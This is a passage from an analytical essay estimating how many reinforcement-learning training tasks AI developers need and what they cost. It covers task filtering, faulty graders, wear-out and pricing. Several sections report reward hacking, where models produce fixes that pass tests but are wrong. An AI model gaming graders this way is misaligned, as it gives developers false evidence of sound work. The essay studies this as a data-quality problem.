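| 0.1 | 40 | 468,000 | 370 | 0.44 |
| 0.25 | 10 | 140,000 | 110 | 0.13 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 20,000 | 16 | 0.02 |

Even a modest value of a greatly reduces the total requirement. At a = 0.25, covering ten times as many kinds of work reduces the requirement for the next one by only 44%, but this is enough to cut the total by almost nine-tenths. At a = 0.5, the factor falls well below one tenth, so the range at the start of this section excludes the strongest version of the hypothesis.

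The diminishing returns in Dong and colleagues' experiments are consistent with both the escape velocity view and the opposing one. Later environments would add little if the model had already learned most of what the environments had in common, or if the remaining difficulties were specific to each job. The first explanation is hard to accept in full because the model's average score was 38.5% after 1,978 environments, and a model that had learned the common skills should arguably do better. But the model had only 8 billion weights, and a larger one might have learned more from the same practice.

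In a related experiment, Dong and colleagues identified a model's weaknesses, generated new tasks aimed at them and trained it again. On one database test, the first round raised the score from 29.5% to 36.3%, and another raised it to 38.1%. Progress showed no sign of accelerating, but two rounds are too few to establish a trend, and the weaknesses left for the later round may have been harder to fix.

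Patel's main objection is about work that developers can't turn into repeatable practice, such as building a business, winning an election or trading in financial markets. Adding more tasks to the training set won't solve that problem.

According to Patel, developers are betting that practice on repeatable tasks will teach skills general enough for this other work. The model would try things, notice mistakes and learn the details of a new situation while working. Its memory of one long session could replace the six months a new employee often needs to become productive.

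Patel doubts that this will be enough, partly because today's models store what they learn during a session very inefficiently. He calculates that Llama 3 70B uses about 35 million times as much storage for each token in a session as its weights devote to each token of training text. When the session ends, the model also loses what it learned, unless developers find a good way to put it into the weights.

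The objection is right that some work depends entirely on transfer, but that doesn't mean transfer will fail there. Human campaign managers don't train by replaying the same election many times either. They can use skills from other work, such as judging whether a poll is reliable or noticing that a message has annoyed volunteers. The two sides disagree about how many of these skills a model could learn from repeatable tasks.

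Patel's own forecast falls between the two views. He expects RL to produce agents good enough to begin real work, after which they could improve from experience in jobs close to those they already know. In that case, the training set would only need to make a model a passable beginner in each occupation. If the model can't learn on the job, transfer has to make it competent before it starts.

### A measurement that would decide between them

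Existing experiments mostly measure how well a model does on unfamiliar work immediately after training. A test of escape velocity would measure how much more practice the model needs to learn that work. The experiment suggested earlier for finding a GPT-3-like threshold could be extended to do this. After training on 10, 100 or 1,000 kinds of work, each copy of the model would practise a new kind until it succeeded on, say, 80% of fresh cases. The experiment would count the distinct tasks each copy needed, with the number of rollouts per task held constant.

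If a were 0.25 in the formula above, the three copies would need about 56, 32 and 18 tasks, compared with about 100 each without transfer. If the numbers fell at first and then levelled off at around 30, common office skills would explain the reduction, and covering more occupations would eventually stop making new ones easier to learn.

People outside the developer's company should choose the new kinds of work after the training set is final, so that the work stays unfamiliar. The sample should also include long tasks and jobs with unwritten local rules, since short tasks with clear instructions could make transfer look much stronger than it would be in real jobs.

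Patel's examples need a different test because they have no practice tasks for the developer to count. The developer could let each copy run many small online shops with real customers for six months, with the same starting money and access to help. Many shops would be needed because luck could easily hide a small difference. If copies trained on more kinds of work earned consistently higher profits, practice on repeatable tasks would be transferring to work that can't be repeated. Success at running a shop wouldn't prove that the model could run an election campaign.

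Developers could provide some evidence sooner by publishing how many tasks their models needed in each new domain to reach a given standard. A falling number would be consistent with escape velocity, although better pretraining could also explain it. Until someone publishes such figures, a transfer factor of 1 is convenient for the illustrative calculation. The true factor is probably lower for well-documented office work and could be much higher for work that depends on unwritten local knowledge.

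## Allowing for unusable and worn-out tasks

The totals so far assume that the model can learn from every task. But developers discard many tasks because they are too hard or too easy for the model, or because the grader is faulty. Good tasks also stop being useful once the model has mastered them. The 1.06 million tasks in the base case are therefore better read as the number of usable tasks, and a developer would have to make more.

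### Too hard or too easy

Suppose each rollout either passes or fails, independently of the others, and the pass rate is p. All G rollouts in a group succeed with probability p^G, and all fail with probability (1 − p)^G. Identical scores teach the model nothing, so the useful groups are those with at least one success and one failure:

chance of a useful group = 1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G

| Pass rate | 8 rollouts | 16 rollouts | 64 rollouts | 128 rollouts |
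|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 15% | 28% | 73% | 92% |
| 25% | 90% | 99% | over 99% | over 99% |
| 70% | 94% | over 99% | over 99% | over 99% |
| 99% | 8% | 15% | 47% | 72% |

Several of the people Barber and Denain interviewed wanted a pass rate of at least 2–3%. With groups of 16 attempts, a task with a 2% pass rate would waste most of its computing time. A task with a pass rate of zero may also be impossible. One founder would accept such a task only if a second person had solved it without seeing the answer. Another interviewee suggested mixing tasks with pass rates of 0%, 5% and 30%, because some of the hardest become learnable as training continues.

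One interviewee would drop a task once the model passes it 70% of the time. Almost every group of attempts is still useful at that rate, but the computing time would probably teach the model more on other tasks. *Don't Let Gains FADE* (2026) argues that hard problems give more informative updates but fewer usable batches, and recommends starting with them and moving towards medium difficulty as success rates rise. Dropping tasks at 70% makes less sense if the aim is a model that can work unsupervised. Even at a 99% pass rate, nearly half of all groups of 64 attempts contain a failure to learn from, though the developer has to run many uninformative successful attempts to find it.

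A training set's average pass rate is a poor guide to how many groups will be useful. In *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 9 billion weights on 512 tasks from SWE-Gym, a public training set of real software bugs. Before training, the model succeeded in about 48% of its attempts. If every task had that pass rate, 99% of groups of eight attempts would have been useful. During training, 62% were useful, because the model nearly always solved or nearly always failed many of the tasks.

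*Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* (2026) reports a similar figure from much smaller training runs, with 36% of groups all wrong and 14% all right. Choosing harder tasks from the same pool produced fewer all-right groups but more all-wrong ones, so the share of useful groups rose by only 1.7 points. Accuracy did not improve.

In *LEGO-RL*, Du, Jiang and colleagues (2026) used a difficulty filter that removed most of their usable tasks. They began with 36,884 coding tasks. Basic checks of validity, variety and complexity left 22,806, and removing those that they couldn't run or grade reliably left 21,681. They then had a model attempt each task four times and kept the 2,699 that it solved one, two or three times. In a random sample from the unscreened pool, the model never solved 73% of tasks and always solved 13%. Training on 951 screened tasks improved the model's score on unfamiliar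 tasks, while training on 951 unscreened tasks did not change it.

But four attempts are too few to identify all the useful tasks. A task with a true pass rate of 5% has an 81% chance of failing all four times, yet a group of 64 rollouts on it would be useful 96% of the time. A developer with a larger computing budget could have kept many of the tasks that Du and colleagues discarded. The usable share therefore depends on the model and the group size as well as the tasks.

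### Faulty graders

A grader can reject correct work or accept incorrect work. In one SWE-Gym task, the instruction was to make a program warn users that a certain kind of input would soon be unsupported. It didn't specify the wording, but the test required the exact sentence that the original programmer had written. In one group of eight rollouts, every attempt added a warning, but only two passed, both using that sentence. Four others failed only because of their wording, so training on this group rewards the model for guessing the sentence.

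Public benchmarks give some idea of how common such faults are. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the 731 public tasks in SWE-bench Pro, a widely used coding test, were broken. Some tests required details that the instructions left out, and others checked so little that incomplete work could pass. Some instructions were misleading or omitted requirements.

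An automated filter picked out 286 suspicious tasks. In one review, AI agents examined these tasks and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 of them broken. In a separate review, software engineers judged 249 broken. Neither review covered the other 445 tasks, so the true number of broken tasks could be higher. *SWE-bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes an independent audit of the whole set that found 15% to 24% of tasks unsolvable, a narrower category than broken.

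An earlier audit shows how much the choice of tasks affects the fault rate. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports serious faults in 59.4% of the 138 tasks it examined. OpenAI's o3 model had not consistently solved any of these tasks in 64 attempts, and faulty tasks are more likely than sound ones to be in that group. If the benchmark's other 362 tasks were all sound, the overall rate would be 16%. Three experts had reviewed each task in 2024 before OpenAI published the benchmark, so even fairly careful human checking misses many faults.

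Training sets could be better or worse than benchmarks. Both of these benchmarks take their tasks from changes that programmers made to existing projects. OpenAI points out that programmers write tests to check their own change, and that such tests may reject other good solutions. A supplier that writes the instruction and grader together can avoid this mismatch. But private training sets don't get the public scrutiny that benchmarks do. A researcher at an AI company told Barber and Denain that many suppliers use AI to copy websites, and that the copies are buggy and useless for training.

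Zhang and colleagues' audit of SWE-Gym is more direct evidence, and the defect rate is higher. They had two language models compare every test condition with the bug report. If either model suspected that a condition was unfair, both wrote alternative fixes and ran the tests on them. A task counted as faulty only if its tests rejected a fix that a model considered reasonable. By this standard, 55% of 2,001 tasks were faulty. The models' judgements are open to some dispute. Two of the researchers checked 45 of the suspect conditions without seeing the verdicts, and agreed that for 33 of them, neither the bug report nor the existing code settled what the test required.

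There is less evidence from outside coding. *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds* (2026) reports that 12.4% of tasks in generated websites passed the builders' own check but were impossible according to two further checks. Repair reduced this share to 2.3%.

The opposite error, rewarding bad work, is harder to measure. It includes reward hacking and honest mistakes that the grader misses. Zhang and colleagues found that, on the tasks they audited, at least 26% of the distinct fixes that passed broke something else in the program. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, looked at successful attempts from two other public training sets and classified 6.9% and 5.4% as wrong. Part of the gap comes from definitions, since Rajan counted only fixes that mishandled a case described in the bug report.

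A loose grader doesn't necessarily make a task useless. When Zhang and colleagues added tests that caught about a quarter of the bad fixes, the model's scores on separate benchmarks did not change detectably. But those benchmarks may have missed the same kind of error, so the result is only weak evidence that loose graders are harmless.

Developers can't find all these faults before training begins. *Avalon-M1* (2026) describes a project with 147 environments in which developers searched the training records for suspicious scores and behaviour every one to three days. Any task they withdrew at that point had already used computing time.

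### Difficulty and defects overlap

Multiplying the share of tasks that pass a difficulty filter by the share with sound graders would be wrong, because a broken task often looks like a hard one. In Zhang and colleagues' original training set, the tests rejected correct fixes in 74% of the tasks that the model never solved, compared with 20% of those it sometimes solved. After they added one missing sentence to the instructions of a task that the model had never solved, the model succeeded in seven of eight attempts.

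Dropping the tasks that the model never solved removes many faulty graders, but these graders do the least harm. They produced under 1% of the useful groups, so they hardly affected what the model learned. The faulty tasks that the model sometimes solved produced 19.5% of the useful groups, and a filter based on pass rates keeps them.

Zhang and colleagues also trained the model on 512 audited tasks of similar difficulty. This version scored 2.4 and 2.7 points higher on two coding benchmarks than the one trained on the original tasks. Replacing the never-solved tasks with others that the model sometimes solved gave no comparable gain. The differences are small and averaged over three runs with one small model, but they suggest that an estimate should count a task as usable only if someone has checked its grader.

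### Choosing a usable share

The usable share is the fraction of tasks that are sound and of a difficulty the model can learn from. Zhang and colleagues started with SWE-Gym's 2,438 tasks, removed unusable and duplicate ones, and repaired or removed faulty ones, which left 1,087. The model solved 570 of these in some but not all of eight attempts, so the usable share was only 23% of the original set. Another 138 sound tasks were too hard at first but might become useful later.

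Other projects report very different rates. *D3-Gym* (2026) covers scientific data analysis, *ML-AutoResearch* (2026) covers machine-learning research, and *FACET* (2026) covers command-line work. *Tool-R0* (2026) and *ProgAgent* (2026) train models to use software tools.

| Project | Candidates | Kept | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues | 36,884 | 2,699 | 7% |
| *D3-Gym* | 5,111 | 565 | 11% |
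| *Tool-R0* | 10,000 | 2,000 | 20% |
| Zhang and colleagues | 2,438 | 570 | 23% |
| *ML-AutoResearch* | 1,000 | 555 | 56% |
| *FACET* | 7,852 | 6,078 | 77% |
| *ProgAgent* | 250 | 215 | 86% |

Much of the variation comes from what each project counted. ProgAgent's 250 candidates had already passed an earlier check. Tool-R0 kept a balanced set of 2,000, so many of the 8,000 tasks it left out may have been usable. The ML-AutoResearch figure includes tasks of any difficulty, and GPT-5 beat the starting solution on only 360 of the 555, with up to 256 attempts at each.

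Repairing failed tasks can also greatly increase the number of usable ones. Only 38% of the FACET tasks that reached validation passed on the first try, and repairs recovered more tasks than had passed initially. Mined coding tasks seem harder to repair, since Zhang and colleagues' repairs worked in only 184 of 588 attempts.

A small published training set may have been selected from a much larger number of tasks. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning* (Dylan Patel and AJ, 2025) makes this point about the 3,995 problems in Qwen3's reasoning stage. Each had to be new to the model, as hard as possible while still within its abilities, and part of a broad mix of subjects. Finding such problems takes a lot of filtering and many trial runs.

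In the illustrative calculation, half of the tasks made are usable. That share is optimistic for tasks mined from old code and perhaps pessimistic for tasks that experts write and revise until they work. The developer has to make 2.1 million tasks to get 1.06 million usable ones, which doubles the total task-time to 1,700 continuous years, or 7,400 working years. At SWE-Gym's usable share of 23%, the developer would have to make 4.5 million tasks with 3,600 continuous years of task-time. At ProgAgent's 86%, 1.2 million tasks and 990 continuous years would be enough.

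The model is still trained only on the usable half, so training needs hardly any more computing. If the developer tests every candidate with four rollouts, as Du and colleagues did, screening takes 8.5 million rollouts, compared with 136 million for training, assuming two passes with 64 rollouts per task.

### How quickly tasks wear out

Tasks that were useful at the start of training may be too easy by the end. In one of Du and colleagues' training runs, the share of groups with identical scores rose from 44.7% in the first pass through the tasks to 51.4% in the third and final pass. In another, it stayed at about 43%, because enough hard tasks had become solvable to replace those that had become easy. *D²Evo* (2026) reports a sharper change, with the share of medium-difficulty problems in two maths sets falling steeply after a single pass.

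Developers can repeat the filtering during training, as *Efficient Agentic Reasoning Through Self-Regulated Simulative Planning* (2026) describes, or bring in new tasks. *A-RSI* (2026) automatically replaces the task pool when fewer tasks produce mixed results or the model's accuracy has risen enough.

Tasks also wear out from one generation of models to the next. According to OpenAI, the best score on SWE-bench Pro's public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. That net gain equals about three-quarters of the tasks the best model failed at the start. The scores may exaggerate the improvement, since some tests accept incomplete work and models may have seen some solutions in pretraining. Developers have also invested most in coding, so tasks in other fields, such as bookkeeping, might last longer.

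Graders can also wear out as models improve. Rajan asked two Claude models to find fixes that would pass a benchmark's tests but behave differently from the correct fix. The older model did this on 22% of 49 tasks and the newer one on 58%. Both could see the tests, which a model in training normally can't, so neither figure can be used as a defect rate for training. But the difference suggests that a grader good enough for this year's model may need repairs before the next one trains on it.

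If tasks wear out, a developer needs a yearly supply as well as an initial stock. Let N be the number of usable tasks needed at any time, u the usable share, w the fraction that wears out each year and T the number of years after the first set is complete. Then

total tasks made = (N / u) × (1 + w × T)

The table applies this to the base case over three years, with a usable share of one half. The wear rates are illustrative, and a rate of 200% means an average task lasts six months.

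| Wear per year | New tasks per year | Total tasks made after three years | Task-time in continuous years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 2.1 million | 1,700 |
| 25% | 530,000 | 3.7 million | 3,000 |
| 50% | 1.06 million | 5.3 million | 4,300 |
| 100% | 2.1 million | 8.5 million | 6,800 |
| 200% | 4.3 million | 14.9 million | 11,900 |

If more than about 33% of tasks wear out each year, replacements will outnumber the original set within three years. They may also take more task-time than the table allows, because replacements for tasks that have become too easy will often be longer as well as harder.

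### Reuse

The table counts worn-out tasks as losses, but a task usually wears out because the model has learned all it can from that task. If a model can reliably prepare adjusting journal entries, nobody has to replace the easy ones. The developer needs new tasks only where the model has nothing left to learn from the existing ones and still isn't good enough for the job. For instance, it might get every routine entry right and still make mistakes when two companies merge their books. A wear rate taken from benchmark scores would therefore overstate how many tasks are needed to reach a fixed standard of competence. It is a better guide to how many tasks developers will buy if they keep trying to make each model more capable than the last.

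A developer can also use the same task many times. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) compared training runs with the same total amount of practice but different numbers of distinct maths problems. Using each problem up to 25 times did no significant harm, but using each 100 times led to overfitting, meaning the model did worse on new problems. The experiments covered only maths, and repetition may be riskier in an office simulation, where a model could memorise a particular company's files.

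Old tasks may become useful again when a developer starts from a new pretrained model that has never practised them. Tasks chosen for one model can also work for another. Du and colleagues chose their 2,699 tasks by testing one Qwen model, then successfully trained another on them, using three agent programs. The two models were fairly similar, though, and a much stronger one might find most of the tasks too easy from the start.

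Some methods keep easy tasks useful for longer. *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning* (2026) starts the model partway through an incorrect attempt, so that it has to recover from the mistake. In an accounting task, the model might start with a spreadsheet that already has an expense in the wrong month. This could teach a useful skill without a new task, but it wouldn't introduce the model to kinds of work missing from the old tasks.

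A task that is no longer suitable for RL can still serve as a test or provide successful attempts for a later model to imitate. Barber and Denain's interviewees report both uses. Suppliers also sell the same tasks to several developers, which reduces the number of tasks the industry has to make, but each developer still needs a full set to train on.

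## Pricing the tasks in money and expert labour

AI developers and their suppliers don't publish task prices, so pricing the base case's 1.06 million usable tasks means relying on interviews with people in the industry. The best public figures come from interviews that Barber and Denain published in January 2026, based on calls with nine people and written answers from nine more.

### Prices for tasks and environments

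Several of the 18 agreed on a range of $200 to $2,000 per task. One founder of an environment company said that $20,000 was possible but rare, and prices that high are for especially complex software engineering. It is hard to estimate an average from the range because nobody knows how many tasks sell at each price. A developer who bought ten $200 tasks for every $2,000 one would pay about $360 per task on average.

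A copy of an ordinary website costs about $20,000, according to SemiAnalysis. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees put a good copy of a complex product such as Slack at around $300,000. If each copy supported 300 tasks, the environment would add about $67 per task for the ordinary website and $1,000 for the complex product. SemiAnalysis reports that OpenAI has bought hundreds of website copies for ChatGPT Agent, and that developers reuse them for later models. At $20,000 each, 500 copies would have cost only $10 million.

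Two founders independently told Barber and Denain that developers pay four to five times as much for exclusive rights. ChinaTalk's *Piggybacking to the Frontier* (2026) describes a premium of the same size, which American developers pay to keep their training methods confidential. The premium also compensates suppliers for giving up sales to other customers, which would have cost almost nothing to fulfil. If the $200 to $2,000 range includes both exclusive and shared tasks, the premium could explain much of the spread.

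Comparable prices from later in 2026 are scarce. 虎嗅网's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site, quotes 1,000 to 3,000 yuan (about $150 to $440) for a record of a user's behaviour in an application and about 10,000 yuan ($1,500) for a record of a complete piece of work. The amounts are similar, but these records are a different product. They can help a developer write a task, but they don't include a grader.

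### The base case in dollars

The table shows the cost of the base case at three points in the reported range, along with versions that need a tenth as many tasks or ten times as many. All the totals are illustrative.

| Price per task | 106,000 tasks | 1.06 million tasks (base case) | 10.6 million tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| $200 | $21 million | $210 million | $2.1 billion |
| $1,000 | $106 million | $1.1 billion | $11 billion |
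| $2,000 | $213 million | $2.1 billion | $21 billion |

At $1,000 per task, the base case costs $1.1 billion, or about $1.2 million per occupation, which is small for any occupation that employs tens of thousands of people. The 59 million tasks in the compute-based central case would cost $59 billion at the same price, but they are shorter and might be cheaper to make.

The price of an accepted task already includes the cost of rejected ones, because a supplier that throws away half its drafts has to recover their cost from the tasks it sells. With a usable share of one half, suppliers have to make 2.1 million tasks to get 1.06 million good ones, but multiplying 2.1 million by the price of an accepted task would count the rejected drafts twice. An extra allowance makes sense only for tasks that the developer pays for and then discards, for example because its newest model finds them too easy.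 If it discards a fifth of its purchases, it has to buy 1.33 million tasks, and the bill rises to $1.3 billion.

The cost of environments is hard to separate from the cost of tasks, because suppliers often build and sell the two together. If every environment held 300 tasks, the base case would need about 3,500 environments, which would cost $71 million at the website price and $1.1 billion at the Slack price. The total at $1,000 per task would therefore double if the reported task prices leave out environments and most office work needs copies as elaborate as Slack.

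### Should a task cost as much as the compute it uses?

In August 2025, Erdil and colleagues predicted that developers would soon pay a few thousand dollars for each task used to train their main models. They reasoned from the cost of computing. At the time, xAI charged customers $15 per million tokens for text from its Grok 4 model. A developer that uses its chips for training gives up the chance to sell their output at that sort of price. If a rollout has 500,000 tokens and the model makes 64 rollouts, one training run costs

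500,000 tokens × $15 per million × 64 = $480 per task

If a task is used five times across experiments and training runs, the lifetime cost is $2,400. This assumes a length of 500,000 tokens, which was a forecast for 2026. At the 100,000 tokens typical in August 2025, five uses cost $480, which is why the essay also says that spending much less than $500 on a task was already inefficient.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had separately reached a much lower figure in *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* (2025). He guessed that a long rollout on a hard software task costs between 10 cents and $1, and that a model might make 100 to 1,000 rollouts, which gives $10 to $1,000 per task. When a reader pointed him to Erdil and colleagues' essay, he replied that it probably overstated, by a factor of ten or more, what developers would spend on the average environment within a year.

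The two estimates agree on the number of rollouts, since five uses with 64 rollouts each make 320, but they differ on the cost of each rollout, which Erdil and colleagues put at $7.50. Greenblatt argued for a lower cost because companies charge customers easily three times what the computing costs them, and because they also train on many smaller tasks that need fewer tokens. He accepted that much of the gap disappears for the hardest software tasks. The reader who questioned him added that rollouts on such tasks often run to millions of tokens.

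The table shows how much each assumption matters. The $480, the $2,400 and Greenblatt's range come from the two essays, and the other results are illustrative. The last row combines seven-hour tasks, from the base case, with 50,000 tokens per hour of human work, from the compute-based estimate.

| Assumptions | Tokens per rollout | Price per million tokens | Rollouts | Compute per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
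| Erdil and colleagues, 2025 rollouts | 100,000 | $15 | 320 | $480 |
| Erdil and colleagues, 2026 forecast | 500,000 | $15 | 320 | $2,400 |
| The same forecast at a third of the price | 500,000 | $5 | 320 | $800 |
| 2025 rollouts at a third of the price | 100,000 | $5 | 320 | $160 |
| Greenblatt | not given | not given | 100 to 1,000 | $10 to $1,000 |
| Base case, seven-hour tasks | 350,000 | $5 to $15 | 320 | $560 to $1,680 |

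Erdil and colleagues' figure of $2,400 is based on a group size of 64, which is reasonable for other developers. With the group size of 16 that DeepSeek used for R1-Zero, the figure falls to $600.

Anthropic's filing for its stock-market listing supports both sides of the argument about prices. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) reports that the company took in $16.3 billion in revenue in the first half of 2026 and spent $2.4 billion on serving customers. Its revenue was therefore nearly seven times its serving cost, an even larger markup than Greenblatt suggested. But Anthropic said that customers wanted more computing than it could supply. A company in that position loses sales when it uses computing for training, so the customer price is a fair measure of what training costs it, at least for small changes in the amount of training.

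Even if the $2,400 figure is right, it doesn't follow that a developer should pay a similar amount for the task itself. If data and compute are complements, spending on both should grow together, but that doesn't determine the ratio between them. Whether expensive tasks are worth buying depends on how much the extra money improves their quality.

An invented example shows when it pays to buy more expensive tasks. One supplier charges $500 for a task, and half its tasks are sound. Another charges $1,500, and 90% are sound. The developer finds the bad ones only after training on them. If each task uses $2,400 of compute, a sound task costs $5,800 from the cheap supplier and about $4,300 from the expensive one. If each uses only $100 of compute, the figures are $1,200 and about $1,800. The two suppliers cost the same when a task uses $750 of compute. That amount lies between Greenblatt's lower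 figures and Erdil and colleagues' forecast, so the disagreement about compute affects which supplier a developer should choose. Testing tasks with a few rollouts before training would favour the cheap supplier, because bad tasks would then waste less compute.

### Did the price forecast come true?

Erdil and colleagues' forecast covered about a year, ending in August 2026. Five months into that period, Barber and Denain's interviewees still gave $200 to $2,000 as the usual price range per task, with a few thousand dollars just above it. No public survey has repeated the question since, so the forecast for the typical task remains unconfirmed, but it was probably too high. Greenblatt's correction implies an average of a few hundred dollars or less, which fits the lower part of the reported range.

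The forecast may have been more accurate for the tasks developers valued most. A task that costs $1,000 without exclusive rights would cost $4,000 to $5,000 with them, and SemiAnalysis reports that Anthropic often signs exclusive contracts with new suppliers. Greenblatt himself thought it more plausible that companies would pay a lot for some high-quality environments than that the typical environment would be expensive.

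Erdil and colleagues also expected developers to rely less on cheap tasks from large numbers of low-paid contractors and more on full-time specialists who spend months on a project. OpenAI and xAI have been building their own data teams, which is some sign of this shift. But the contracting business kept growing. *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”* (茄子, 2026) cites a report by The Information that Mercor, which supplies developers with expert contractors, had revenue of $614 million in the first half of 2026, 70% more than a year earlier. Many of Mercor's contractors are well paid, so its growth doesn't show that developers still want cheap tasks.

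### What developers spend

In September 2025, The Information reported that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on RL environments over the following year. Greenblatt had estimated that a large AI company could spend $1 billion on environments if it gave them a twentieth of its budget. He calculated that this would buy 10 million environments at $100 each, 1 million at $1,000 or 100,000 at $10,000. He used "environment" to mean something close to a single task. For each environment, $100 would pay for about an hour of a decent software engineer's time. Engineers would often make similar environments in batches, so a company could still afford several days of work on a batch.

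At $1,000 per task, the budget Anthropic discussed would almost cover the base case. It is not publicly known whether Anthropic spent that much, and some of the money would have gone to more coding tasks rather than new occupations.

The amount is small next to the company's computing bill. Josh You of Epoch AI puts that bill at nearly $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026 in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (2026). A better comparison leaves out the cost of serving customers. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic spent at least $5.9 billion on computing for training, research and internal use in the first half of the year. Half of the $1 billion would be 8% of that.

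Greenblatt expected spending on environments to be about a tenth of spending on RL compute. The 8% is close to his estimate but not directly comparable, because it measures planned spending against a total that includes much more than RL. His reason for expecting a gap still seems sound. A company can buy more computing power from an established industry, but if it suddenly wants ten times as many good tasks, it has nowhere to order them.

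Chinese developers' spending is another rough indication of demand. The six largest spend about $500 million a year with American data companies, according to industry sources quoted in *Isti dobavljači rade za OpenAI i Kinu* (2026), Forbes BiH's account of a Forbes investigation. ChinaTalk says that only part of such spending goes on RL environments. Some of it buys standard sets that American developers already own, so adding Chinese and American spending together would overstate how many different tasks exist.

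### From dollars to expert hours

At $100 an hour, $1,000 buys at most ten hours of expert time. A million tasks at $1,000 each would use up to 10 million hours, or 5,000 working years. The table gives the same conversion for the base case.

| Price per task | Expert hours per task, at most | Expert labour-years in the base case, at most |
|---|---|---|
| $200 | 2 | 1,100 |
| $1,000 | 10 | 5,300 |
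| $2,000 | 20 | 10,600 |

As with the dollar totals, these hours include work on drafts that the supplier later rejected. The real number of hours is lower because the price also covers managers, software and profit. Mercor pays about two-thirds of its revenue to contractors. If that share applied here, a $1,000 task would include 6.7 hours of expert work, and the whole base case would include about 3,500 working years.

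Even $1,000 per task is suspiciously little, because an average task in the base case takes a skilled person seven hours. That wouldn't pay an expert to do the task once, let alone write the instructions, assemble the files and test the grader. The $200 price is possible only if the answer already exists, as when a supplier mines old code for bugs that somebody has fixed. Tasks that experts write from scratch must either be much shorter than seven hours or cost more.

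The illustrative training set described earlier took five hours of building for each hour of task-time. At that ratio, a seven-hour task needs 35 hours of labour and $3,500 in wages, so its price would be about $5,250 if contractors again receive two-thirds of it. The base case would then cost $5.6 billion and take 18,600 working years. Resale could lower the price for each buyer. A supplier that sells the same task to five developers for $1,000 each collects $5,000, nearly the full $5,250. A task with a low price can therefore still have taken a lot of labour, and the limit of ten hours holds only for a task with a single buyer.

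The hourly rate also varies widely. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reports that recruiters were advertising up to $400 an hour for attorneys in October. At that rate, $1,000 buys two and a half hours. A general office task wouldn't need an attorney, but a developer that wants to cover law, medicine and engineering can't assume $100 an hour for every task.

### Is the workforce large enough?

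*Стартап Mercor платить понад $1 млн на день експертам у різних галузях* (Мінфін, February 2026), a summary of Business Insider's reporting, put Mercor's workforce at more than 30,000 contractors, who together earned over $1.5 million a day at rates of up to $100 an hour. That averages about $50 per contractor per day, or half an hour of work at the top rate. Most of them must have worked part-time or had no project for long periods, so the number of contractors greatly overstates the amount of labour.

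Payments are a better guide. At $100 an hour, $1.5 million a day buys about 2,700 working years of labour a year. By June, Mercor's revenue had reached an annual rate of $2 billion, two-thirds of which would pay for about 6,700 working years at the same hourly rate. If all its contractors had worked only on the base case's tasks, they could have put in the 5,300 working years needed in about ten months, or in five if their pay averaged $50 an hour.

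Mercor has the highest reported revenue of several such companies. Inc. Russia, citing TechCrunch, reported in August 2026 that Handshake's revenue was running at more than $1 billion a year and Micro1's at $500 million. SemiAnalysis believed in January that Surge's was close to $1 billion. With Mercor's revenue, these figures add up to about $4.5 billion a year. If two-thirds of that went to contractors at $100 an hour, it would pay for 15,000 working years, almost three times the base case.

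Much of this labour goes into other work, such as comparing a chatbot's answers or testing finished models. Scale AI, another large supplier, told Alex Kantrowitz that more than half of its training work involved RL, up from probably less than a quarter six months earlier (*Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says*, 2026). If half of the labour at the four companies went into RL tasks, they could supply the base case in a little under nine months. With a transfer factor of 10, the same workforce would need seven years.

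The existing workforce could therefore supply the labour for the base case, even if each task takes several times as long as its price suggests. But this compares only total hours, and a surplus of programmers wouldn't help a developer that needed actuaries or hospital administrators. Nobody publishes how the hours divide between professions.

### Managing the people who make the tasks

Barber and Denain's interviewees worried less about finding experts than about supervising them. One founder called maintaining quality during growth the main bottleneck and said "managing them and doing quality control is hard". Another said the difficulty of making more tasks at the required standard kept the company from earning more.

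Recruiting experts is easier than checking their work. A supplier can advertise a high hourly rate and wait for applications, and Mercor claims to have more than five million experts in its network, according to TrustList's *Mercor raises $750 million at a $20 billion valuation* (2026). But a faulty grader may show up only when another expert solves the task or a model attempts it many times, so checking a task takes almost as much skill as writing it.

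A researcher at one of the newer AI companies said that some contractors may let a language model write the tasks they are paid to write. A tired expert who is paid by the task has a strong incentive to do this. The resulting task could be fluent and plausible but carry the model's mistakes into the grader.

How projects treat their workers can make this worse. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes a communications specialist whose project sharply cut the time allowed for each task and withheld pay when she ran over. The project's workforce tripled at about the same time. This is one person's account, but it shows how a project can grow quickly while giving each worker less reason to check difficult details.

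To get the whole base case within a year, a developer would need its suppliers to deliver about 4,300 accepted tasks every working day. If a reviewer could properly check four a day, the suppliers would need more than 1,000 reviewers, each of whom knew the occupation well enough to notice a bad task and had enough experience with models to foresee how a model might cheat. SemiAnalysis counts more than 35 companies that specialise in RL environments, most of them with fewer than 20 employees. A contract worth $1 million a quarter, which Barber and Denain's interviewees regard as fairly normal, buys 1,000 tasks at $1,000 each. The developer would need 266 such contracts running all year.

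Using many suppliers moves some of the work to the developer. SemiAnalysis believes that Anthropic buys from more than a dozen environment companies, has built a platform to manage them, and has made them use particular software frameworks in most fields. Developers also have to check whether the purchases help. 虎嗅网 reports that Chinese developers now train models with and without a supplier's data to measure its effect, and have blacklisted suppliers whose data was messy. Each test uses computing time and researchers' attention, so a developer can't run one for every small batch.

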